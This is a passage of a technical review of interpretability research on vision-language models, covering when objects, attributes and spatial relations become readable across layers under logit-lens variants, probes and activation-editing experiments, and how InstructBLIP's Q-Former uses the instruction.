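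$$\tilde h^{m} = \tilde h^{m-1} + w_m\,\big(\tilde a^{m} + \tilde f^{m}\big)$$

Here *ã* is the attention output when the position can attend only to itself, and *f̃* is the feed-forward output. A token on the tree retains information from other patches that it received in earlier layers, but it can no longer get "pole" from other positions. After the last layer, the output matrix turns the result into word scores.

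The factor *w* is 1 for the first 80% of the model's layers and then falls steadily to 0.01. The team weakened the last layers because those layers push hidden states towards the next word of the text, and iLens often recovered fewer concepts without the weakening. Setting every *w* to 0 would give the ordinary logit lens.

A word that iLens finds must come from the chosen hidden state and the model's weights, but the weights also contain knowledge. If a token encodes "banana", a later feed-forward network may add "yellow" even if the banana in the photograph is green. The model also does not normally process tokens that attend only to themselves, so its later layers may not process them as they would other tokens.

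### First emergence depth

The team tested 14 models, with 50 samples for each kind of concept. Objects came from COCO, a set of photographs with labelled everyday things, and attributes and relations came from Visual Genome. Colours and shapes also came from CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple solids.

At every layer, the team checked whether the target word was among the ten highest-scoring vocabulary entries for at least one image token on the object. For a relation, tokens on either of the two objects counted. The first emergence depth is the relative depth of the first layer where this happens, or 100% if it never does.

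| Concept | Source | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object | COCO | 13.7% | 10.4% | 8.9% |
| Attribute | Visual Genome | 39.8% | 29.6% | 27.9% |
| Non-spatial relation | Visual Genome | 68.2% | 53.3% | 52.8% |
| Colour | CLEVR | 18.5% | 9.5% | 15.7% |
| Shape | CLEVR | 13.0% | 36.8% | 17.7% |

Taken at face value, the figures for Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers, put objects at about layer 5, attributes at layer 14 and relations at layer 25. The order was the same for Qwen3.5-27B and Show-o2-7B, which can also generate images.

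The CLEVR results don't fit so well. Colours are attributes, but they emerged nearly as early as COCO objects, and slightly earlier in InternVL3.5-8B. Within the same CLEVR scenes, colour also emerged before shape in four of the five models, even though a solid's shape (such as "cube") is effectively its name.

This result is also harder to attribute to the model's prior knowledge, because a cube can be any colour, whereas most trees are green. The late figure for Visual Genome attributes may therefore reflect the particular attributes labelled there more than attributes in general.

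### Late or never found

The average mixes two things, which are how late a concept appears and how often it fails to appear at all. If a share *q* of the concepts is never found and the others first appear at an average depth *d*, the reported figure is

$$\bar D = (1-q)\,d + q \cdot 100\%$$

Suppose iLens never finds 60% of relations, which are counted as 100% depth, and finds the rest at 20% depth. The average depth is then 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 20% = 68%, almost exactly the figure for Qwen3-VL-8B, even though no relation appeared late.

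The whole order in that model could arise this way. If iLens found every object but missed 30% of attributes and 63% of relations, and everything it found first appeared at a depth of 13.7%, the averages would be the 13.7%, 39.8% and 68.2% in the table. The average for relations would be the same if iLens found every relation, but only at about layer 25.

In the same experiment, the target word was among Qwen3-VL-8B's top ten in 77% of layers for objects, 40% for attributes and 19% for relations. If every word stayed in the top ten after first appearing, these figures would equal 100% minus the first emergence depth, or 86%, 60% and 32%. Dividing the measured figures by these shows that, after first appearing, objects remain readable for about 89% of the remaining layers, attributes for 67% and relations for 59%. Concepts that iLens never finds add nothing to either number, so they cannot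 distort this ratio.

InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3.5-9B show the same order. Even when iLens finds a relation, the word for it stays in the top ten less consistently than an object's name. This supports the claim that relations are harder to read from image tokens, but not that they appear in later layers.

### Competition for the top ten

The target word is ranked against the entire vocabulary, which has 151,936 entries in Qwen3-VL-4B. Suppose that, for an image token on a red bus, "bus" ranks third, "red" fortieth and the next colour five-hundredth. Under the top-ten rule, the object counts as identified but its colour does not. Since "red" still ranks far above every other colour, the hidden state may identify both the bus and its colour, with words such as "vehicle", "road" and "window" keeping "red" out of the top ten.

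Relations face more of this competition. For a man holding a pole, "hold" has to outrank words for the man, his hand, his clothes and the pole, which all describe something at a particular patch. Common words may also have an advantage over rare ones, and Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not report matching the three kinds by word frequency.

The method's treatment of synonyms could also favour some concepts. It accepts several forms of a word, such as "refrigerator" and "fridge", as long as each is a single entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary. A concept with many common synonyms has more chances to reach the top ten, while one whose usual name takes two entries has fewer.

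The search area has the opposite effect. A relation can appear at a token on either object, so iLens has more tokens at which to find it. But iLens reads one position at a time. If one token represents the man and another the pole, and the model computes that he is holding it only when a text position attends to both, no single image token contains the relation. iLens would then miss it at every layer, even if the model answered a question about it correctly.

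The instructions differed too. Unlike in LLaVA's usual input, they came before the image, so the image tokens could attend to them. The instruction for COCO was about objects, the one for Visual Genome was about attributes or interactions, and the one for CLEVR named shape and colour. CLEVR's colours may therefore appear early partly because the instruction mentioned colour. That can't explain why colour usually appeared before shape, since the same instruction named both.

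A fairer test would use the same photographs and the same instruction for all three kinds of concept, match the target words for frequency, and compare each word with an equal number of alternatives. It would also separately report the share of concepts that were never found and the depth at which the others were found.

### A different ranking from the logit lens

The team ran the ordinary logit lens on the same samples, with the following first emergence depths.

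| Concept | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Object (COCO) | 41.0% | 26.6% | 50.2% |
| Attribute (Visual Genome) | 78.2% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
| Non-spatial relation (Visual Genome) | 77.6% | 53.7% | 82.0% |
| Colour (CLEVR) | 81.0% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

With the logit lens, objects still appear first, but attributes and relations are practically tied in two of the three models. In those two models, CLEVR colours appear last, whereas with iLens they appear almost as early as objects. A researcher using only the logit lens could have concluded that InternVL3.5-8B processes relations such as who is holding what well before it processes the colour of a cube.

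The two methods differ much more for colours than for relations. In InternVL3.5-8B, running the later layers lowers the figure for colours from 71.3% to 9.5%, while the figure for relations stays at about 53%. Early image tokens evidently contain colour in a form that the later layers can turn into a word. The later layers of this model barely help with relations, either because no single token contains the relation or because the model hasn't computed it yet.

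Two other methods support the iLens order of objects, then attributes, then relations in these three models. J-Lens uses an average linear approximation of the later layers, and Patchscopes inserts the hidden state into a different prompt and lets the model continue from there. But both used the same photographs, target words and top-ten rule as iLens, so their agreement doesn't remove the problems with the scoring.

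### What the image tokens contain at the start

A method that asks about one property at a time avoids most of the competition between words. De Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, note that lenses mostly return the name of the object. They instead fix a question, such as which word best describes the object's colour, and approximate the whole language model's response to it with a linear function of the image tokens at the input:

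$$z_t = w_t \cdot J\,(\hat v - \hat v_0)$$

Here *v̂* is the average of the image tokens on the object, *v̂*₀ is the same average over a set of example images, and *w*ₜ is the output vector for word *t*. The matrix *J* describes how the model's final hidden state changes when the image tokens change slightly. *J* depends on the question, so the same image tokens can yield "taxi", "yellow" or "metal".

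The researchers tested the method on sets of four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The figures below come from the version that used 16 examples.

| Property | Linear readout at the input | Full model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | 78.7% | 82.3% |
| Colour | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Material | 78.9% | 89.5% |
| Shape | 65.5% | 74.2% |
| Activity | 84.9% | 90.2% |

Much of the information about colours, materials and activities is thus already in the image tokens before the language model's first layer, and a linear function can extract it from them. Accuracy was higher for activities, the closest of these properties to a non-spatial relation, than for names. The task becomes harder without examples of the right answer, and accuracy was 42.3% for activities absent from the example images.

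The result doesn't show when relations become available, because an activity such as hanging belongs to one object, while holding links two. It is evidence against treating the iLens depths for attributes as the point where a model recognises them. Krojer and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion for image tokens in general, finding that most resembled suitable words in context from the input onwards.

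### Attributes first in the vision encoder

If the tokens already contain this information when they enter the language model, researchers have to look for the order of recognition in the vision encoder. In *Reading Images Like Texts*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked there in LLaVA-1.5-7B and found the opposite order, with attributes recognized before objects.

They cut the encoder off after each layer in turn and sent its intermediate output through the connector into the language model. At layer 25 of the language model, where the logit lens works best for LLaVA, they decoded one word for each image patch. A picture of a bear on a rock became a grid of words, which they sorted into attribute words such as "fur" and "yellow" and object names such as "bear" and "rock".

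The first encoder layers decoded mostly to punctuation and blanks. Averaged over 50 photographs from GQA, the share of attribute words began to rise at layer 5, peaked at about layer 15 of 24, then dropped suddenly as object names became dominant. The team also used the decoded words to answer POPE's questions about whether an object was present. Accuracy stayed at or below chance level (50%) until about encoder layer 12.

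This sequence makes sense for a network that starts from small patches. A patch of fur looks furry by itself, but the encoder has to combine it with other patches to identify it as part of a bear. The encoder may still represent the fur after attribute words drop off, because the grid shows only the top word for each patch, and "fur" disappears once "bear" ranks higher.

The connector is a bigger problem. LLaVA's training fitted it to the encoder's late output, but here it receives vectors from much earlier layers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the connector should still work because each layer's output remains part of the running total. That is only partly convincing, since the connector was never trained on the early part without what later layers add to it. The punctuation in the first layers may therefore reflect a mismatch with the connector rather than a lack of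 meaning.

The result doesn't directly contradict iLens, because the two methods apply to different networks. An encoder can detect yellow fur before it identifies a bear, and the language model can still produce the word "bear" from the encoder's finished tokens before "yellow". In that case, the order across the language model's layers reflects how concepts turn into words after most of the recognition has taken place.

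### Plates, hats and bowls in LLaVA

The iLens experiments did not include LLaVA or InstructBLIP. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) studied objects and attributes, but not relations, in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used more than 6,000 photographs with labelled colours, materials and shapes.

Their probe, VELens, starts from the logit lens but uses ranks. For each image token and layer, it finds the best-ranked form of the target word and calculates the share of competing words below it:

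$$s = \frac{\text{number of competing words ranked below the target}}{\text{number of competing words}}$$

"Red" is ranked only against the other ten colours, so its score is 1 if it ranks above them all, even if it is fortieth in the whole vocabulary. The object word is ranked against the rest of the vocabulary. A simple classifier then combines the scores from all layers to predict whether the image tokens contain evidence for the concept.

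The researchers also trained classifiers on single layers and found that evidence generally grew stronger with depth, but not in a fixed order. In Qwen2.5-VL, evidence for materials was already strong in the early layers, while evidence for colours and objects rose sharply near the end. In LLaVA, evidence for objects grew more gradually. The researchers concluded that there is no universal layer at which visual evidence becomes accessible.

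The Qwen result puts an attribute ahead of the object, but this is not a clean reversal of the iLens order, because ranking a word above 14 other materials is a different task from ranking it above a whole vocabulary. The result still shows how much the ranking depends on the set of candidate words.

In three examples from LLaVA, objects also differed in when their names and attributes could be decoded. Tokens on a plate decoded to nothing useful until the middle layers, where they gave "plate", "white" and "round". Tokens on a hat and a bowl gave the object's name in the earliest layers, and "red" and "glass" later. The hat and the bowl fit the order that iLens found, but the plate doesn't, because its name and attributes appeared at roughly the same depth. These examples are only illustrations, with five randomly chosen tokens per object.

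In knockout experiments, questions about attributes and about relations depended on the image at similar layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B, so there is no sign of an order here either. None of this is a direct test of all three kinds of concept in LLaVA, and neither iLens nor *Encoded but Unused* includes InstructBLIP.

### Readable attributes and wrong answers

Veikherman and colleagues mainly asked why models get attributes wrong. Either the image tokens lack the evidence for the right answer, or they contain it and the model fails to use it. For 84.4% of LLaVA's wrong answers and 70.0% of Qwen's, the probe found evidence for both the object and its correct attribute.

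Since a probe can make mistakes, they also calculated a lower bound. They added noise to the object in the picture, enough to weaken the evidence but not to change the right answer, and counted how often the probe then found nothing. They assumed that the probe finds nothing at least as often when the evidence is truly missing. If μ is the share of errors in which the evidence was present but unused, then

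$$\mu \ge 1 - \frac{P(\text{probe finds nothing})}{P(\text{probe finds nothing after noise})}$$

Both probabilities refer to the questions that the model originally got wrong. For LLaVA, the numerator is 0.156, and the reported bound of 77.5% implies a denominator of about 0.69. For Qwen, the bound is 61.0%.

Some "errors" may be disagreements about labels, because the dataset uses simplified colour categories that count beige as white and silver as grey. The probe also combines all layers, including the late ones where LLaVA-1.5 hardly uses its image tokens. If LLaVA-1.6 behaves similarly, evidence that becomes readable only in those late layers would count as encoded but unused, even though it took that form too late for the model to use.

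An intervention suggests that the model could have used at least some of the evidence the probe found. The researchers strengthened attention from the text to the object's patches in every layer, multiplying the weights by about 7.4 before rescaling them. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, but about three quarters of the errors with evidence remained, so too little attention to those patches explains only some of them.

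### Whether having a name matters

Objects may have an advantage in these experiments simply because they have familiar names. *VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to match a marked point or shape in one image with one of four candidates in another. Some targets had common names, such as a bicycle pedal or a star, while others had none, such as the joint between two bicycle tubes or a randomly generated squiggle.

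Qwen3-VL-8B matched common shapes correctly 99.7% of the time and squiggles 57.1% of the time. The image tokens contained enough information to do better. When the researchers instead chose the candidate whose hidden states at the best layer were most similar to those of the marked shape, accuracy for squiggles was 86.1%.

In Gemma-3-12B, the logit lens decoded a pictured star into words unrelated to the picture up to about layer 30. Rough descriptions such as "triangle", "reddish" and "pointed" appeared around layers 31 to 33, followed by "star" at about layer 34. The deepest layers gave "five", presumably for the star's five points. In this example, descriptive words came before the name, as in LLaVA's vision encoder and unlike the general order in iLens. The logit lens also decoded a squiggle as "legs".

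To measure how well the decoded words separate two shapes, the team compared the set of top words for one shape, *A*, with the set for the other, *B*:

$$D = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The distance is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they share no words. From layer 4 onwards, the distance was larger for named shapes than for squiggles in both Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B.

The researchers then taught two smaller models arbitrary names for the squiggles. They trained the models on single images, never on matching shapes across two pictures. Random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

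| Names taught | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma-3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.0% | 30.5% |
| Random strings, such as "0QK2Z2" | 62.8% | 65.1% |
| Human names, such as "John" | 70.2% | 41.0% |
| Names of ordinary objects, such as "cup" | 86.0% | 50.5% |

Every set of names helped, even meaningless strings. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the names that raised accuracy most also increased the distance between the decoded words most. This is good evidence that learning a name can bring image tokens closer to language and make them more useful. The best type of name evidently depends on the model, since random strings helped Gemma most.

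But a model can also learn to match shapes without turning them into distinct words. When the team trained the same two models directly on matching squiggles, both reached 98.7% accuracy on new squiggles and at least 99% on simple mazes, which they had not seen in training. Qwen3-VL-2B was more accurate after this training than after learning the names of ordinary objects, although its decoded words were less distinct.

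The experiments didn't cover relations, but the result limits what a lens can show about them. A model may be able to use information in its image tokens about a man and a pole even if "hold" isn't in the lens's top ten at any layer.

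## Spatial relations: where things are and how they are related

To answer "Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?", a model has to locate the door and the bed, compare their positions, and answer with a word the question allows. Each step can fail separately. A model may locate both objects but fail to compare their positions, or compare them correctly but choose the wrong word.

Spatial relations are easier to study than non-spatial ones like holding, because researchers can measure each object's location separately from the relation between the objects. In most models, location becomes readable well before the answer does. The relation appears anywhere from the first layer to the last third of the network, depending on which step an experiment measures.

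### The position of each patch

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict the row and column of every image token. In the vision encoders of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B, the probes could predict position from the early layers but largely failed by the last ones. In the language models, probe performance started low, rose quickly and peaked around layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 13 in the 13B version and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B.

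Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, trained similar probes and tested them on other photographs. The probes peaked near layer 14 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in the 13B version and layer 10 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two teams' results differ by one or two layers on the same LLaVA models, so the exact peak layer means little.

A language model can recover much of this information by counting. LLaVA's image tokens arrive row by row, so the token in row *r* and column *c* (both counted from 0) has the index

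$$i = 24r + c$$

Token 50 is therefore in row 2, column 2, whether that patch shows bare wall or part of the door. The probes show when the model represents each token's position in the grid, but not when it represents where the door is.

### Locating an object

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also asked the models to draw a box around a named object and, separately, to list the objects in the picture. They measured each box's overlap with the correct one as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The score is the share of boxes whose overlap passes a threshold, averaged over thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The team then replaced or shuffled image tokens at the input of the language model.

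| Change to the image tokens | LLaVA-1.5-7B, box | LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | InternVL3.5-8B, box | InternVL3.5-8B, naming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.3% | 58.1% | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Object's tokens replaced by an average token | 5.9% | 19.4% | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| Tokens shuffled within the object | 35.3% | 58.4% | 37.7% | 83.2% |
| All image tokens shuffled | 1.9% | 62.4% | 4.7% | 81.2% |

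Replacing the same number of random tokens hardly changed the scores, so both tasks depend on the object's own tokens. Shuffling all the tokens ruined the boxes but not the naming. The models can therefore recognise a bed without using its location, but they draw boxes mainly from the order of the tokens. Shuffling would do less damage if they relied on positions the vision encoder had encoded in the vectors.

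The team calls its explanation "containerization", meaning that an object's tokens together mark out a region and their arrangement inside it doesn't matter. When the researchers copied some of an object's tokens into the surrounding patches, the predicted box grew to match. The shuffling results fit this explanation well in LLaVA but poorly in InternVL3.5, whose box score fell by almost half when tokens changed places within the object.

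In LLaVA, blocking the text's attention to the object hurt performance most in the early to middle layers. The attention heads that mattered most for boxes were mostly in layers 11 to 16, about where the position probes peak. In InternVL3.5, the corresponding heads were in layers 16 to 22, long after the probes' peak at layer 7, so a position that probes can read can go unused for many layers.

### Correct relations without accurate boxes

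Liu and colleagues used the same kind of token replacement to study spatial relations. They used 614 photographs from What's Up, a test set that shows one household object in a given position relative to another, such as to its left or behind it. The models had to draw a box around each object and choose the right relation from four options. The target is the object whose position the question asks about, and the reference is the object it is compared with. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

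| Tokens replaced | Target's box | Reference's box | Relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 84.5% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Target | 19.6% | 86.3% | 94.8% |
| Target and a one-token border | 2.6% | 84.7% | 89.7% |
| Reference | 84.3% | 25.6% | 95.8% |
| Reference and a one-token border | 83.3% | 4.3% | 92.8% |

The model could still identify the spatial relation even when its bounding boxes were scored as wrong. Liu and colleagues conclude that a model needs a coarse sense of the layout but not precise boundaries, which is a reasonable reading of the table. The results don't show that the model can skip locating the objects, because a box that overlaps the correct one by 40% counts as a failure even though it is good enough to tell left from right.

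The team also replaced only one object at a time. In a picture with only two objects, if the bed is still visible at the left edge, the door is probably to its right. Blocking the text's attention to the objects' tokens in every layer reduced LLaVA-1.5-13B's relation accuracy much more, down towards chance.

The border matters because neighbouring patches also carry information about the layout. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2-VL-7B pictures of three objects in a row or column. They trained probes on the objects' tokens at the language model's input to predict which of the three positions each object was in. The probes were almost perfect, and their predictions on background tokens formed strips aligned with the objects. The vision encoder had evidently spread information about the layout to tokens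 throughout the image, so deleting only an object's own tokens leaves some of that information in place.

The encoder's output can thus preserve coarse order even where the exact row and column can't be read from it. This may also explain why shuffling destroys bounding boxes, which need fine coordinates, but nobody has tested the effect of shuffling on relations in these models.

The replacement experiment shows nothing about relations for LLaVA-1.5-7B, because the model chose the right relation 24.8% of the time before any tokens were replaced, and guessing would give 25%. The 13B version reached 40.2%.

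### When the answer becomes readable

Liu and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the answer position. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the correct relation stayed near chance in the early layers, rose sharply after layer 19 of 28 and reached about 97% at the end. In LLaVA-1.5-13B it climbed gradually to about 40%, and in the 7B version it stayed at chance throughout. Positions were most readable around layers 10 to 14, so the team describes the model as first representing the layout and then deriving the relation.

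Only the results from Qwen clearly support this, because LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't get the relation right at any depth. Even in Qwen, the lens measures the third step, and the model may have compared the two objects many layers earlier.

### A relation readable at the first layer

*Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the relation much earlier in a study of wrong answers. It examined models that could choose between "left" and "right" but failed once the question also offered "behind". The study collected 55 such cases from seven models, including 16 from LLaVA-1.5-7B. In each case, the model answered correctly with the two original options in either order, and adding a third lowered its accuracy by at least 80 percentage points. In 97.7% of the errors, the model chose the added word.

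For each model, the team trained a probe on the last token's hidden state, using 800 examples the model answered correctly, and tested it on examples the model got wrong. At its best layer, the probe identified the true relation with an average accuracy of 0.998, compared with 0.25 for guessing. Accuracy was already above 0.92 at the first layer in every model.

In a control with a blank image, the probe's accuracy fell to 0.137, so it did not get the relation from the wording of the question. In another control, with randomly permuted training labels, accuracy was 0.245, so the probe had not merely memorised examples. Training and test scenes were also separate.

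But each of the three sets of scenes contained a single pair of objects, such as a red sphere and a blue cube, always the same distance apart and seen from a fixed camera. A probe could therefore succeed by sorting pictures into four types, such as red on the left and blue on the right, without a representation of "left of" that would also work for a door and a bed. The team doesn't report training a probe on one pair and testing it on a new one, which would distinguish the two possibilities.

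Early success does say something about the vision encoder. At the first layer, the last token has had one chance to collect information from the image, and the image tokens have not yet exchanged any inside the language model. Suppose the last token takes an even average over the objects' tokens, and each token is just the sum of a part for what it shows and a part for where it is. Then the two mirror-image scenes give the same total:

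$$(s_{\text{sphere}} + p_{\text{left}}) + (s_{\text{cube}} + p_{\text{right}}) = (s_{\text{sphere}} + p_{\text{right}}) + (s_{\text{cube}} + p_{\text{left}})$$

No probe could tell them apart. Either the attention already gave more weight to one of the objects, or the encoder had combined each object's identity with its position in a way that a sum cannot express. The strips that Cui and colleagues found in the background make the second explanation plausible. In that case, the last token would hold a summary of the scene from which a probe can decode the relation, although the model has not yet computed it.

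The answer was determined in much later layers. Ma and colleagues copied the last token's state from the two-option question into the three-option question, one layer at a time. This fully restored the right answer only at layers about 60% of the way through the models or later.

The researchers attribute the failure to the meanings of the words. Adding an irrelevant option such as "violin" lowered accuracy by only 16.7 points, compared with 97.8 for a spatial word. When they retrained only the language model, on scenes with a single new pair of objects, accuracy on the three-option questions rose from 2.2% to 91.7%. This is good evidence that the visual information was sufficient and that the failure lay in the language model.

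It is weaker evidence that the model had identified the relation and then gave the wrong answer. When the team kept two options but replaced the wrong one with the troublesome word, accuracy was only 16.3%. A model that chooses "left" over "right" but "behind" over "left" may never have identified the relation.

### Arrows in diagrams

Arrows are a different kind of relation because the picture shows the connection explicitly. Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, drew simple shapes, some joined by arrows, and trained probes at each of the 36 layers of Qwen3-VL-4B. The probes detected which arrows existed fairly well, and about equally well at every layer, but their accuracy on an arrow's direction was close to chance throughout.

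The model's answers showed the opposite pattern. It was right about direction 92.1% of the time but identified which objects were connected only 51.2% of the time. The model must therefore have had information about direction that the probes missed, probably because they read attention maps averaged over heads and generation steps, not hidden states. The probes' near-chance result is therefore weak evidence about when the model computes direction.

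Other diagrams are harder. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL answered questions about node colour and line style accurately but scored near chance on edge direction and multi-step paths. Geetha and colleagues named both shapes in their question about direction, which indicates where to look and may account for part of the difference.

### Reading and editing the same states

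In *SpatialProbe*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested probes on objects absent from their training data, which avoids the main weakness of the sphere-and-cube scenes. They studied 18 models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, on computer-generated tabletop scenes. They probed four places: the object's image tokens at the language model's input, the same tokens at a later layer, the object's name in the question, and the answer position.

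They rescaled accuracy so that guessing gives 0 and perfect performance gives 100. For a question with *K* possible answers,

$$s = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

"Position" covers left or right, near or far, and above or below. "Orientation" is the direction that an object or one of its parts faces, and "geometry" is whether two blocks fit together.

| Where the probe reads | Position | Orientation | Geometry |
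| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image tokens at the input | 87.7 | 48.6 | 19.4 |
| Image tokens in the language model | 93.9 | 58.1 | 19.6 |
| Object's name in the question | 86.1 | 52.4 | 4.9 |
| Answer position | 84.5 | 54.0 | 4.3 |
| The model's own answers | 51 | 15 | 0 |

With two possible answers, a score of 84.5 means the probe is right about 92% of the time, and a score of 51 means the model is right about 76% of the time.

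The first three rows overstate how well the models represent relations. For a question about two objects, the probe received the difference between their hidden states:

$$\text{score} = w \cdot (h_{\text{door}} - h_{\text{bed}}) + b$$

If each state contains its own object's location, this subtraction produces the relation even when the model never compares the two, because the researchers have made the comparison themselves. The answer position has only one state to read, so the score of 84.5 there is much better evidence that the model represents the relation. However, that score comes from the best of 12 layers and doesn't show at which layer the relation first appears.

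To find out whether the models use these states, Yang and colleagues moved them towards the average state for a different answer:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\Pi\,(\mu_k - h)$$

Here *μ*ₖ is the average for answer *k*, Π keeps only the directions that distinguish the answers, and α sets the strength of the edit. For above and below, editing the image tokens at the input made the model give the new answer 36.9 percentage points more often than a random edit of the same size. For left or right and near or far, the edit worked at the object's name, where it produced the new answer 14.8 and 24.4 points more often than a random edit. Removing the spatial information from the image tokens lowered accuracy by at most 6.4 points more than a random edit did, so the models probably store it in several places.

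Vision-language models don't always make good use of the spatial information they encode. When one cube was above another and also appeared higher in the picture, the models were right 90.0% of the time. When height in the picture conflicted with the true relation, they were right only 34.8% of the time, although the probes still read the true relation with 81% to 96% accuracy. The models relied on height in the picture instead.

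### From the object's name to the answer

Other editing experiments show when location information reaches the text tokens. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, ran models on photographs and their mirror images and exchanged part of the hidden states between the two at one layer. Exchanging the image tokens changed the answer in early layers but not in late ones, as the three-phase account predicts. Exchanging all the text tokens changed it only in late layers, and exchanging just the object names changed it in a narrow band of middle layers.

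To isolate what the names carry, the team placed objects in each cell of a four-by-four grid. For every object *o*, they subtracted the average state of its name over all the cells from its state in cell (*i*, *j*), then averaged over *N* objects:

$$\Delta(i,j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o}\big(\phi_o(i,j) - \bar\phi_o\big)$$

The result is a vector that represents a location regardless of which object is there. Across 11 models, using these vectors to move an object to the opposite side reversed the preferred answer in a median of nearly two thirds of cases, compared with 29.5% for noise of the same size.

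Wang and Xu (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying*, made similar edits in ten models asked which quadrant of a picture contained an object. Editing the object's name had almost no effect in layers 0 to 8 and started to change answers around the middle layers. In InternVL3-8B, which has 28 layers, the effect peaked at layer 12 for the name and at layer 20 for the last token.

Wang and Xu take the delay as a sign that the location is present early but goes unused. However, they edit a state by adding a multiple of the difference between the averages for two quadrants. If the location hasn't yet reached the name, those averages are nearly equal and the edit adds almost nothing. They didn't measure that difference in the early layers, so the delay may only show when the location arrives.

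Cui and colleagues found that the last token in Qwen2-VL-7B held the position of the square being asked about shortly before it held the square's colour. They asked the model for the colour of a square next to another one, then replaced the last token's state with its state from a run with a different picture and question. Replacing it at layers up to 19 did not change the answer. At layers 20 to 22, the model named the colour of the square in the original picture that was in the position the other question called for. From layer 23 on, it gave the colour of the square in the other picture.

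### Why relations seem to come late

Spatial relations seem to emerge late mostly because the model compares objects at the text positions rather than in the image tokens. LLaVA's image tokens are processed without access to the question that follows, so they would have to hold a relation for every pair of objects it might mention. A picture with ten objects has 90 ordered pairs, while the text positions need only the one relation the question asks about. This explanation is consistent with Salazar and colleagues' patching experiments. It also implies that methods like iLens, which read image tokens, can miss the relation.

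SpatialProbe supports this in a different way. When a question described an object being moved, the new position became readable at the object's name and at the answer position, but not at the object's image tokens. This happened even though the description came before the image, so the image tokens could attend to it.

The model compares locations somewhat later than it identifies them, because the names have to receive the locations first. But in the experiments on names, that transfer happens in the middle layers, not near the end. The sharp rise after layer 19 in Qwen2.5-VL mostly reflects when the model converts its answer into one of the options.

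Failure to use information explains wrong answers better than it explains timing, but it doesn't explain every wrong answer. Kang and colleagues found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B answered wrongly about photographs, the locations stored at the objects' names tended to be wrong too, and the later layers had used those wrong locations. Blurring parts of the photographs suggested that the vision encoder had often failed to find the right object. Editing an object's stored height also changed the model's answers about depth, so the model may not represent depth separately.

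## InstructBLIP and other designs: does the order of stages hold?

Most of the experiments so far used models that, like LLaVA, place the image tokens before the question and feed the encoder's output into the language model only at its input. Other designs change one or both of these choices. A stage that moves or disappears in such a model may depend on LLaVA's design. The comparison is imperfect because the models also differ in their training data and language models.

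### How the question enters InstructBLIP's connector

InstructBLIP's encoder divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches, and the Q-Former collects information from them with 32 learned queries. The queries attend to one another and to the words of the instruction through self-attention. They attend to the patches through cross-attention, which occurs in every other block, as *Semantically Grounded QFormer for Efficient Vision Language Understanding* (2023) describes. Leaving out normalisation and the feed-forward network, a block with both kinds of attention computes

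$$Q' = Q + \mathrm{SelfAttn}(Q;\,[Q,T]), \qquad Q'' = Q' + \mathrm{CrossAttn}(Q';\,V)$$

Here *Q* stands for the query states, *T* for the states of the instruction's words, and *V* for the patch vectors. The positions before each semicolon receive information from the positions after it.

Self-attention comes first, so *Q*′ can already reflect the instruction when the model compares it with the patches. The same query can attend to the patches of the bed when the question is "What colour is the bed?" and to those of the door when the question is about the door. The language model then receives the resulting vectors, followed by the instruction as ordinary text.

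Dai and colleagues measured how much this helps by training versions whose Q-Former did not receive the instruction. The table shows accuracy on five tests not used in training, for versions built on two language models.

| Test | FlanT5-XL, with instruction | FlanT5-XL, without | Vicuna-7B, with instruction | Vicuna-7B, without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GQA | 48.4 | 45.9 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
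| ScienceQA | 70.4 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 55.2 |
| IconQA | 50.0 | 45.8 | 43.1 | 41.2 |
| VizWiz | 32.7 | 25.1 | 34.5 | 32.4 |
| iVQA (video) | 53.1 | 47.5 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

Withholding the instruction from the Q-Former always lowered accuracy, but with Vicuna, accuracy fell by only one point on GQA, the source of many of the questions in the layer experiments. For such questions, Vicuna can evidently do most of the selecting itself. The gains from including the instruction don't prove that the Q-Former attends to more relevant patches, because it could instead pass on information about the task, such as the kind of answer required.

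Unlike in LLaVA, the language model in InstructBLIP also stayed frozen throughout training. Dai and colleagues used Vicuna, whose layers therefore never adapted to images. Any fusion in those layers uses processing that Vicuna learned from text, applied to vectors that the Q-Former learned to supply.

### What survives the connector

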